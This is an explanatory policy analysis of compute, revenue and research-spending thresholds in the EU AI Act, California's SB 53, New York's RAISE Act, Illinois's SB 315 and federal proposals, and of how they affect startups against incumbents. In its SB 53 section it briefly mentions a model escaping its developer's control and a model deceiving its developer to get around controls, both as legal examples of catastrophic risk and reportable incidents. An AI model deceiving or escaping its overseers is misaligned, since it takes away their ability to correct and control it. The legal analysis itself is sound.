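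Exceeding one-third of the original compute takes a lot of training. By the six-FLOP rule, compute is proportional to the number of tokens for a model of a given size, so a company adapting a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have to train it on more than 5 trillion additional tokens. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the guidelines substitute one-third of the relevant threshold: 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other.

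Take a startup that fine-tunes an open-weight model with 4 × 10^23 FLOP, for about $560,000. Its position depends on which model it picked.

| Compute of the original model | Limit for the modifier | Cost of reaching the limit | Does the startup become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | $0.46 million | Yes |
| 9 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | $4.2 million | No |
| 3 × 10^25, known | 10^25 | $13.9 million | No |
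| 3 × 10^25, unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | $4.6 million | No |

Even if the startup becomes a provider, it takes on only the lower-tier duties and has to document only its own changes. The last two rows matter more to a company with larger plans. If the original developer keeps its compute figure secret and the startup cannot estimate it, the startup's limit falls by two-thirds. An incumbent's secrecy could therefore bring a company that builds on its model into the upper tier sooner. A modifier that exceeds one-third of a systemic-risk model's compute must notify the Commission and meet all the safety duties.

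The rule lets companies that build on large models use more compute before they count as providers than companies that build on small ones. The Commission reasons that training on the same additional data takes more compute on a larger model, so a proportional limit treats both alike. This is a reasonable way to measure how much a model has changed, but it lets a startup spend almost $14 million adapting a leading company's model without taking on a provider's obligations, while a startup that spends slightly more training a rival from scratch enters the upper tier. SB 1047 had the same bias at higher figures.

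The EU rules mostly close the gap that SB 1047 left for collaborations. Suppose a startup takes a base model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds an equal amount. It has added more than one-third of the base model's compute, so it becomes the provider. The base model's compute also counts toward the total, which is 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. But if the startup added only 2 × 10^24 FLOP, neither company would be the provider of a systemic-risk model under the one-third rule, even though the total would exceed 10^25 FLOP. The rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still assess such a case individually.

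### European challengers and the relief they got

These rules were nearly dropped from the Act over fears that they would burden new firms. In November 2023, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models, the large general models that other products depend on. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. France was home to Mistral AI, a Paris startup only months old, and Germany to Aleph Alpha. Both governments worried that strict rules would prevent such companies from ever catching up with their American rivals.

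In December, the negotiators settled on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier duties for those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission expected that threshold to cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The compromise protected European challengers from the heavier duties by placing the threshold above the models they then had, but it did not protect a challenger that later trained a model above it. Within days, President Emmanuel Macron criticised the deal for regulating foundation models more strictly than Europe's competitors did.

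The Act offers smaller companies some help after they cross a threshold. Its recitals, which explain the law's aims, call for simpler ways for small and medium-sized providers to comply with the lower-tier duties. The Act also requires the reporting commitments in the code of practice to reflect differences in size. The code, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary set of measures for demonstrating compliance. Under its safety chapter, smaller signatories may be exempt from some reporting and can ask the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI models, for support with model evaluations.

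The code may also lower the fixed cost for an entrant, which can copy an accepted procedure instead of inventing one. A company that does not sign the code must explain how its own measures satisfy the law, for example by comparing them with the code, and can expect more requests for information.

The guidelines contain one concession specifically for newcomers. The Commission promised "particular consideration" to companies that had not put a systemic-risk model on the EU market before August 2025, so that they could release one on time. This promise concerns enforcement and does not change the companies' duties.

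Another transitional rule favours incumbents. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 need not comply until 2 August 2027, whereas a new entrant's model must comply from the start. The Commission also treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so an incumbent can keep updating an old model during those two years. The advantage is probably modest, because leading developers replace their models often.

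The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, left this system almost unchanged. The consolidated texts of Articles 51, 52 and 101 show no amendments. The package removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code of practice through an implementing act, but providers can still rely on a code that the AI Office and the member states' AI board have judged adequate. The delays to December 2027 and August 2028 apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or built into regulated products.

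The Omnibus's relief for smaller firms is also mostly unrelated to the compute threshold. It extended several measures to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise but still have fewer than 750 employees. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), growing companies had previously lost support as soon as they exceeded the smaller category. Small mid-caps now get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product under an authority's supervision. Companies therefore lose support less abruptly as they grow, but the rules that apply at 10^25 FLOP do not change.

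### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the European Commission could not punish anyone for breaking the model rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models itself, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Before that date, the Commission said it would still try technical discussions with providers first, and might use its formal powers where discussions were not enough. It also said that most of the relevant providers had signed the code of practice.

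Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August. His firm represents providers, so he has seen the process from their side. He writes that the requests show the AI Office now expects companies to have checked whether they meet the criteria for each tier and to have their documents ready. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions.

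The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff. Small companies may benefit if the staff concentrate on the biggest developers. But a startup that contests its classification needs a prompt answer, and a shortage of experts could make it wait while it pays to meet obligations it may not have.

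### Is compute a good first filter?

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that compute is currently the best metric for a first filter to pick out models that regulators should examine more closely. More compute tends to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm. A developer can easily calculate the figure before training, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without learning trade secrets. A developer that cuts its compute to avoid the rules will usually get a weaker, less risky model.

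Another reason they give for using training compute is that it is proportional to what a developer pays for computing, so a threshold confines the burden to companies with large resources. They accept that this protects smaller developers less as training gets cheaper. The Commission can change the threshold in response.

Sara Hooker made the opposing case in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). At the time, she led the research lab of Cohere, a Canadian developer that competes with much larger companies. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and pointed to small models that outperform much larger ones. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, released in 2024, beat the 180-billion-parameter Falcon model of 2023 and, by the six-FLOP rule, used about a fifth of the training compute.

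Heim and Koessler's own figures support part of this criticism. They cite estimates that fine-tuning and other changes after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 10^25 or more. They reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of a threshold, which is to serve as a first filter. Mistakes at that stage are tolerable, they argue, if a closer examination follows, and other rules can cover dangerous models that need little compute.

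The two kinds of mistake affect entrants differently. If a company matches the leaders' abilities with less compute, the threshold exempts it, which helps competition but weakens safety. The Act's remedy is designation. If a company's training methods are poor, it can cross 10^25 FLOP with a mediocre model and owe the full duties. Newcomers are more likely than experienced laboratories to be in this position. To get out of it, they have to contest the presumption themselves, and the duties apply in the meantime.

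The EU uses compute as more than a filter, since crossing the threshold brings a duty to reduce risks as well as a duty to assess them. Heim and Koessler say that compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must ultimately take, though they would allow precautionary measures that regulators can later lift. Because developers can rebut the classification, the EU's approach is roughly compatible with their view, provided that the Commission answers quickly.

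Unlike the EU, they would count only pre-training compute, because the research linking compute to performance is based on it and because companies fine-tune models too often for recounting each time to be practical. They also noted that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of pre-training compute. That last reason is weaker now, since developers spend far more on reinforcement learning. Still, their narrower count would put the startup in the earlier example at 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP and exempt it. The EU's broader count is harder to evade, but it also covers companies that rely on synthetic data and training after pre-training, which are the methods a smaller developer might use to catch up.

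Hooker recommended thresholds that change as the field advances and an index that combines several measures of risk. A changing threshold would help entrants by keeping the duties on the leaders. An index is less certain to help, because it could impose the testing costs that a compute threshold spares small developers.

### Higher thresholds in the United States and South Korea

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its threshold at 10^26 operations and required less than the EU does. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, describe how they protected the model, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. They did not have to reduce the risks they found. With a higher threshold and a smaller fixed cost, the order posed little danger to startups. But it set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained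 mainly on biological sequence data, so a small specialist developer could have had to report. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

South Korea also chose 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for the safety duties in its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. Developers above it must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and set up a process for handling safety incidents, so the duties resemble the EU's more than Biden's. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, far below the EU's. A Korean startup could train a model with nine times the compute of the EU's threshold and have none of these duties at home, but it would have to meet the EU's duties if it offered the model there.

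## Adding a revenue test: California, New York and Illinois

The EU's compute threshold applies regardless of a company's size, but three American states now combine a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and reserve their heavier duties for those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The compute threshold is meant to identify models that may be dangerous, while the revenue threshold is meant to identify companies that can afford to comply.

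### Two tiers of duty in SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue is a large frontier developer.

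Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Examples are a model that helps someone make a biological weapon and one that escapes its developer's control.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
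|---|---|---|
| Report on releasing a new or substantially modified model | Website, contact route, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish it, follow it, review it yearly, and explain material changes within 30 days |
| Risks from using its own models internally | No duty | Send the state a summary of assessments every three months, or on another stated schedule |
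| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same |
| Public statements | Nothing materially false about catastrophic risk | The same, plus nothing materially false about following the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation, no gagging contracts, notice of rights | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
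| Maximum fine | None in the act | $1 million per violation |

The lower tier's requirements are light. A small developer can put the seven items of its release report in a model card, the technical summary that developers commonly publish with a new model. It will rarely have an incident to report, because three of the four kinds of incident in the act involve actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

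A large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does then, and how it protects the model's parameters from theft. The act sets no safety standard that the framework must meet, but the state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. The company must also give monthly updates to any employee who raises a concern through the anonymous channel, and normally brief its officers and directors on those concerns every quarter.

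Since the fine applies only to large developers, a smaller one that skips its release report or hides an incident faces no penalty under the act. This keeps the burden on entrants light but leaves the state with little means of enforcing the lower tier's requirements.

Employees, however, can take a frontier developer of any size to court over the whistleblower rules. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, thought this part of the bill had received too little scrutiny. Shortly before the final vote, he warned in Out of Control's *More on SB 53* that an employee facing dismissal could bring a weak claim, win an injunction and keep the job for months. The enacted text lets a court grant temporary relief on "reasonable cause", and the order stays in force during an appeal. But the law protects only employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety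 incidents, of whom a startup might have two or three, and the developer can still discipline them for unrelated conduct.

### Affiliates, gross revenue and the previous year

A developer must add its affiliates' revenue to its own. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, anyone it controls, or anyone under common control with it. Google therefore cannot leave the upper tier by training its models in a subsidiary that sells nothing. The same rule puts a new laboratory in the upper tier from its first frontier training run if its founder also controls a retailer with $2 billion in sales.

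A minority investor usually does not control a company, so a startup that has sold 15% of its shares to Microsoft would normally count only its own revenue. The act does not define control, so a startup whose investor has a larger stake and veto rights might need a lawyer's opinion.

Gross revenue ordinarily means everything a company takes in from sales, before subtracting costs. It includes sales unrelated to AI and excludes money from investors. A laboratory that raises $5 billion and sells $50 million of services therefore stays in the lower tier, while one that sells $600 million of services is in the upper tier even if it loses $3 billion.

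Chilson cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Any of them that trained a frontier model would take on the full duties. He expects few to train one, because licensing and adapting someone else's model is much cheaper.

Chilson reads SB 53 as placing no duties on a company that only adapts another developer's model, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the required computing power. The wording is open to some dispute, since the act also counts fine-tuning that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". If he is right, SB 53 has the same gap as SB 1047 for a model that two companies train in turn, each staying below the threshold.

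The revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, which gives a growing company time to prepare. Suppose a startup with a frontier model sells $20 million of services in January 2027 and its sales grow by 10% a month. In December it sells $57 million, an annualised rate of $685 million, but its total for the year is only $428 million. It stays in the lower tier throughout 2028, even if it keeps growing at that rate and takes in $1.3 billion that year. It becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029. Conversely, a shrinking company keeps the full duties for a year after its revenue falls below the line.

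### How California arrived at $500 million

In early July 2025, SB 53 had no revenue test. Every developer above 10^26 operations had to meet all of the bill's requirements, and according to a draft finding, this threshold captured "only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, set out amendments that added a second condition of $100 million in yearly revenue to avoid overburdening smaller startups.

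The committee cited Bommasani and colleagues' conclusion that compute works best as a first filter, which implies that something else should follow it. The committee took the $100 million figure from a transparency framework Anthropic published nine days earlier. The enacted law no longer contains the finding about highly resourced developers.

Amendments of 5 September raised the figure to $500 million and created the lower tier. In its analysis for a hearing on 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the increase among several changes that answered opponents' concerns. Other changes on the list removed the yearly independent audits that the July amendments would have required from 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

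The two rounds of amendments affected developers above 10^26 operations as follows.

| Yearly revenue | Early July: compute only | Mid-July: $100 million test | September: $500 million test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | All duties | No duties | Light duties |
| $300 million | All duties | All duties | Light duties |
| $2 billion | All duties | All duties | All duties |

The September version was much better for the developer with $300 million in revenue but slightly worse for the one with $50 million, which the July amendments would have exempted altogether.

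### New York drops training cost

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a test much like SB 1047's. A frontier model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* says the act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their computing cost more than $5 million. The duties applied to "large developers", companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models.

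Distilling a single cheap model would not have made a startup a large developer. But the act added up spending across models, so a startup that spent $20 million on each distilled model would have become a large developer with its sixth.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). She signed it on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She had proposed scaling the bill back after the tech industry lobbied against it (Ha, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, 2025).

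Hochul signed the amended act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. They also cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports.

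The change moved some developers in each direction. Each company below has trained one model with more than 10^26 operations.

| Cost of computing | Yearly revenue | Original act | Amended act |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | $20 million | All duties | Light duties |
| $70 million | $20 million | No duties | Light duties |
| $70 million | $2 billion | No duties | All duties |
| $150 million | $2 billion | All duties | All duties |

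The amendment helps a startup that spends heavily before it has sales. The second and third companies lose the exemption that cheap computing would have given them under SB 1047.

The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, largely copies SB 53's two tiers. It has no whistleblower section and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. As in California, only large developers face the main fines. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that companies that only use, host or build on others' models are not frontier developers.

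For a small frontier developer, the main difference between the New York and California laws is the deadline for reporting an incident. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. California allows 15 days. A startup that operates in both states needs someone who can recognise a reportable incident and write it up within three days.

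Large developers must also register by filing a disclosure statement that names their main owners and contacts. From 1 January 2027, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. They must renew it every two years, or sooner if the details change. The state can charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the legislation.

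Registered developers must pay "pro rata" shares of the cost of the state office that administers the act, but the assessment clause does not specify what the shares should be proportional to. If five companies split a $5 million budget equally, each would pay $1 million. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold and 0.01% for one with $10 billion. Basing the shares on revenue would avoid giving larger companies this small advantage.

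The office belongs to the Department of Financial Services and is still being set up. In September, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that it had just made that hire. The office opened registration on 10 November, according to *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (Chip Dispatch, 2026). A week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act (*New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, EconoTimes, 2026). Hochul has said that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". If the state adds such expensive technical duties, where the revenue line sits will matter much more than it does now.

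### Illinois adds audits

The Illinois General Assembly sent SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, to the governor on 26 June 2026, and he signed it in July. It sets the same two thresholds as the California and New York laws and imposes much the same duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers' compliance, which neither of the other two states requires.

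The audits begin on 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the requirement applies to it. The law sets rules for auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. Illinois accepts a federal standard as a substitute only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's own.

California's July 2025 amendments had delayed audits until 2030 to give the small pool of qualified auditors time to grow. Illinois allows about 18 months from the law's signing. If auditors are still scarce in 2028, the largest developers will probably find it easiest to hire them. An audit costs far more than a release report, so it gives a developer with revenue just above $500 million a stronger reason to care about the threshold.

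| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement by large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed yearly |
| Share of the state's costs | No | Yes | Fees and assessments |
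| Independent audits | No | No | Yearly |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum main fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws have effectively created a national standard because frontier developers release their models nationwide. An entrant therefore doesn't have to work out three different definitions of who is covered, though it still has to deal with three agencies if its revenue passes the threshold.

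### The case for revenue

The fullest argument for a revenue test came from Appenzeller and Perault of a16z, two months before California added one. They argued that a startup earns substantial revenue only after it has built a model, released it and found customers, and by then it can pay for lawyers and accountants. It spends money on training earlier, when compliance spending leaves it less money to catch up. A revenue test also avoids the question of whose computing to count when several companies have worked on one model.

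They thought a revenue threshold would have to be high, because AI training costs so much that a company can have substantial sales and still be unable to afford compliance. They pointed to two possible models. One was the $550 billion cut-off in the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a competition bill in Congress that applied the figure to a company's market value as well as its sales. The other was the $100 billion revenue threshold in a Texas proposal.

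Thresholds this high would also benefit large developers. A $100 billion threshold would have exempted Anthropic and OpenAI but not Google and Microsoft, two of their largest competitors. Startups would have gained little by comparison, because a startup with $20 million in revenue is already well below the $500 million threshold.

California took only part of a16z's advice. SB 53 still regulates model development, which Appenzeller and Perault opposed. It covers frontier developers based on training compute and uses revenue only to set how much they must do. A startup that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations before it has any sales therefore has duties, though light ones.

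### A model is no safer because its maker earns little

Chilson accepted that exempting small firms could keep the law from shielding incumbents from competition and might encourage new companies to attempt very large training runs. But he thought the exemption contradicted the bill's purpose. If the danger comes from a model's capabilities, a model trained with 10^26 operations is just as dangerous when a small startup trains it. He attributed the exemption to Senator Wiener's coalition-building.

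This is right about risk, but the legislature was using revenue to measure resources and compute to measure danger. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, with the aim that "large frontier developer" cover "well-resourced" frontier developers. The revenue test's real weakness is that it doesn't count resources that come from investors.

A laboratory could raise several billion dollars, train a model far above 10^26 operations and sell nothing. It would not need a safety framework or have to tell the state about risks from using the model internally. If it never released the model, it would not have to produce the seven-item report either. It would still have to report incidents, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and respect its employees' whistleblower rights. Those rights may be the state's best chance of learning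 about a problem at the laboratory.

Chilson also noted that size thresholds in general let a large company pay a smaller, exempt one to do the regulated work. The affiliate rule prevents this only where the large company controls the small one. Under SB 53, an incumbent that trains no frontier models could license a model from an independent startup, and neither would need a framework. An incumbent that trains frontier models would gain less, because it needs a framework for those anyway.

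The legislature acknowledged the gap in the act's findings. It wrote that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but also that models from such companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Chilson advised companies that rely on the exemption to plan as though it will narrow or disappear. A startup deciding whether to train a frontier model has to allow for that possibility, so the exemption is worth somewhat less to it than the current text suggests.

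### What supporters and opponents wanted

Anthropic was the only frontier developer among the supporters of SB 53 listed in the September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The other supporters were mostly AI safety groups, labour unions and civil society organisations, along with a few small technology companies such as Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant. The Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed it unless it was amended. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft were not listed under their own names on either side. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments.

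An incumbent may support a law because it expects the law to hurt rivals, because it can comply easily, or because it believes in the law. Anthropic's letter supporting SB 53 fits all three explanations. Anthropic wrote that the law would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did, so Anthropic would have to change little to comply. It also warned that without the law, laboratories might cut back their safety programmes to compete, and it promised "a level playing field". This is a competitive motive, but the competitors are mostly other large developers. Anthropic also welcomed the exemptions for smaller companies.

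The drafting history is better evidence on the moat question than the letter is. The first revenue threshold, $100 million, came from Anthropic's own framework, so the company was willing to exempt small startups. But that threshold would have left the full duties on a frontier developer with $300 million in revenue, a more serious rival than a startup with no sales. Opponents' concerns led to a higher threshold that spared such a company those duties, and Anthropic still supported the bill afterwards. That support is hard to reconcile with a plan to burden growing rivals, though Anthropic may have preferred a weaker law to none.

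Opposition from trade groups is just as ambiguous. Incumbents' trade groups may oppose a law that costs their members money even if it would cost entrants more. These groups also represent companies of different sizes. Their specific requests are more informative, and one was to regulate "model risk, not developer size".

The California Chamber, TechNet and CCIA, whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, objected that SB 53 left out small developers of potentially dangerous models. They cited the warning by Bommasani and colleagues that thresholds based on a developer's size could miss important companies such as DeepSeek. DeepSeek is weak evidence against the revenue test, because its V3 model of December 2024 fell below SB 53's compute threshold and would have been missed whatever the company's revenue. V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.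 At six FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of the threshold.

If the moat argument is right, incumbents would ask lawmakers to extend the full duties to small frontier developers. But in the same letter, the groups also asked for smaller penalties, less frequent reports and at least 60 days to correct violations, all of which would have made the law easier for entrants too. The groups may have raised the point about size mainly because it was a good argument against the bill. In New York, the industry's lobbying preceded amendments that lowered the fines and moved low-revenue developers with expensive models into the lighter tier.

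## Adding a research-spending test: the federal proposals

The revenue tests in California, New York and Illinois impose only light duties on a laboratory that spends billions of investors' money on frontier models but sells little. Recent federal proposals therefore also use a company's spending on AI research and development (R&D) to decide whether the law covers it.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

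Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the main argument for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They proposed that frontier AI laws identify large developers by a feature of the company, such as yearly research spending, rather than a feature of any one model. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science office, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

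Ball and Ramakrishnan base their approach on financial regulation. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, and a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does later. But a bank's failure can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, so regulators supervise the bank as a whole, often with stricter rules for bigger banks. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Neither danger is a property of a model, so a compute threshold could not identify it.

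They also thought training compute was becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. OpenAI trained its o1 model, released in 2024, to reason before answering, and the model did better the more compute it used on each answer. A threshold based on training compute doesn't include that use. The smaller o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, though it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A developer can also run dozens of small models together, and the combined system may be as dangerous as a large model even if each small model stays below the threshold.

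Counting compute raises its own problems. If a model keeps learning after release, the law might have to count all the computing used to run it. If a developer trains a much smaller model using a more efficient design found by a covered model, someone must decide whether the smaller model is covered too. The EU's guidelines have since settled some of the paper's other questions, such as how to count synthetic data, but American states could each settle them differently.

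Newsom had wanted rules based on a model's actual dangers. Ball and Ramakrishnan objected that if dangerous abilities triggered legal duties, developers would have a reason not to look for those abilities. A threshold based on a company's research spending does not discourage developers from looking.

### The $1 billion trigger

The paper's sample wording for a statute would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. Covered research means work on models that are trained on large and varied data and meant to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a typical person. A drug company could therefore spend $3 billion on specialised chemistry models without being covered.

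Because the research-spending test counts planned spending, it would reach a new laboratory much sooner than SB 53 does. If a founder raises $3 billion in January and budgets half of it for research that year, the duties would begin before the laboratory has a model or customers. SB 53 gives a growing company at least until the following January.

A high spending threshold also limits the burden of compliance relative to a developer's budget. A developer at the $1 billion line would pay 0.2% of its research budget if compliance costs $2 million, and 2.5% if it costs $25 million. Few startups come near the line. Ball and Ramakrishnan count this as an advantage because it reduces the pressure that regulation puts on the industry to concentrate, and lets a government with few technical experts focus on the companies that matter most. They expect the figure to need revising less often than a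 compute threshold, because the group of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the models do.

The sample wording leaves some accounting questions open. Suppose a laboratory buys $1.2 billion worth of chips and uses them for four years. If the law counts the whole purchase at once, the laboratory is covered in the first year. If the law spreads the cost over the chips' life, it counts only $300 million a year, and the laboratory may never be covered. A company with many other businesses would also have to separate its spending on general AI research from its other spending. One proposed alternative is to count only spending on computing, which would leave fewer items to dispute.

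A developer might try to split its research among several companies so that none of them spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example through the common-control tests in banking law. They also count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, so it would be easy to notice if one suddenly split up.

They have a weaker answer to the objection that a spending threshold misses dangerous models behind the frontier. A company that matched last year's leaders while spending $600 million a year would have no duties, even if its model could help someone build a biological weapon. They concede that company-based rules might not be enough if such abilities spread widely. They argue only that the largest developers would still need rules of their own, and admit that they have no very good answer for how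 to regulate the rest.

The paper is also relevant to the choice of baseline, because Appenzeller and Perault would regulate the use of AI rather than its development. Ball and Ramakrishnan examined a Texas bill, HB 1709, that took roughly that approach. It would have required developers, distributors and many business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. The bill might have covered even the use of a chatbot to draft a job description. Such paperwork may deter customers from buying, so a rule on use can reduce a startup's sales even if it doesn't apply to the startup.

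### Anthropic's test of June 2026

Ball and Ramakrishnan had mentioned a hybrid test, combining a model's training compute with its developer's yearly spending, as a sensible intermediate step. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a test of this kind for a federal law. A developer would be covered if it met both of these conditions:

- It develops AI models that require more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute.
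- It earns more than $500 million a year in AI-derived revenue, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The revenue threshold is $500 million, the same as SB 53's and five times the $100 million that California's legislators had taken from Anthropic's July 2025 transparency framework. The compute threshold is the same as the EU's and a tenth of the threshold in the three state laws.

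The result depends on the "and" between the two conditions and the "or" inside the second. Three hypothetical firms illustrate this: Alder, a startup; Birch, a laboratory with rich investors and few customers; and Cedar, which sells services built on many small models.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model's training compute | 3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^24 |
| AI-derived revenue | $40 million | $20 million | $900 million |
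| AI research spending | $300 million | $2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Covered by Anthropic's test? | No | Yes | No |
| If all three figures had to be exceeded | No | No | No |
| If exceeding any one figure were enough | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's test exempts Alder, which exceeds the compute threshold but neither financial threshold. The EU would presume that Alder's model poses systemic risk. Anthropic's test covers Birch because of its research spending, whereas SB 53 would give Birch only the light duties. The test exempts Cedar because no single Cedar model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, although Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would cover Cedar if its research is general enough.

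A drafter who wrote the conditions as one sentence could accidentally change Cedar's position. "More than 10^25 FLOP and more than $500 million in revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending" can be read to mean that research spending alone is enough. Anthropic's layout avoids this ambiguity by putting both financial figures in a single condition.

Few companies will be like Cedar. At $2 per chip-hour, a $1 billion research budget could pay for about seventy training runs of 10^25 FLOP, so almost any general-purpose developer that meets the financial condition will also have passed the compute threshold. The financial condition therefore provides nearly all of the protection for small companies, and a bill that kept only the 10^25 FLOP threshold would protect them much less.

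Including research spending does increase the burden on one type of entrant. Birch may be the challenger Anthropic should worry about, and Anthropic's own proposal would impose full duties on Birch that SB 53 does not. But a $25 million compliance cost would take only 1.25% of Birch's $2 billion research budget, so it is unlikely to stop the company.

The proposal has no lower tier. A laboratory that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP on a research budget of $900 million, and sells little, would have no obligations. Under SB 53, the same laboratory must at least publish release reports and report serious incidents. Once its research budget passed $1 billion, the proposal would require a safety framework, a risk report every six months, an independent evaluator, a security programme covering its whole development environment, and regular attempts to break into its own systems.

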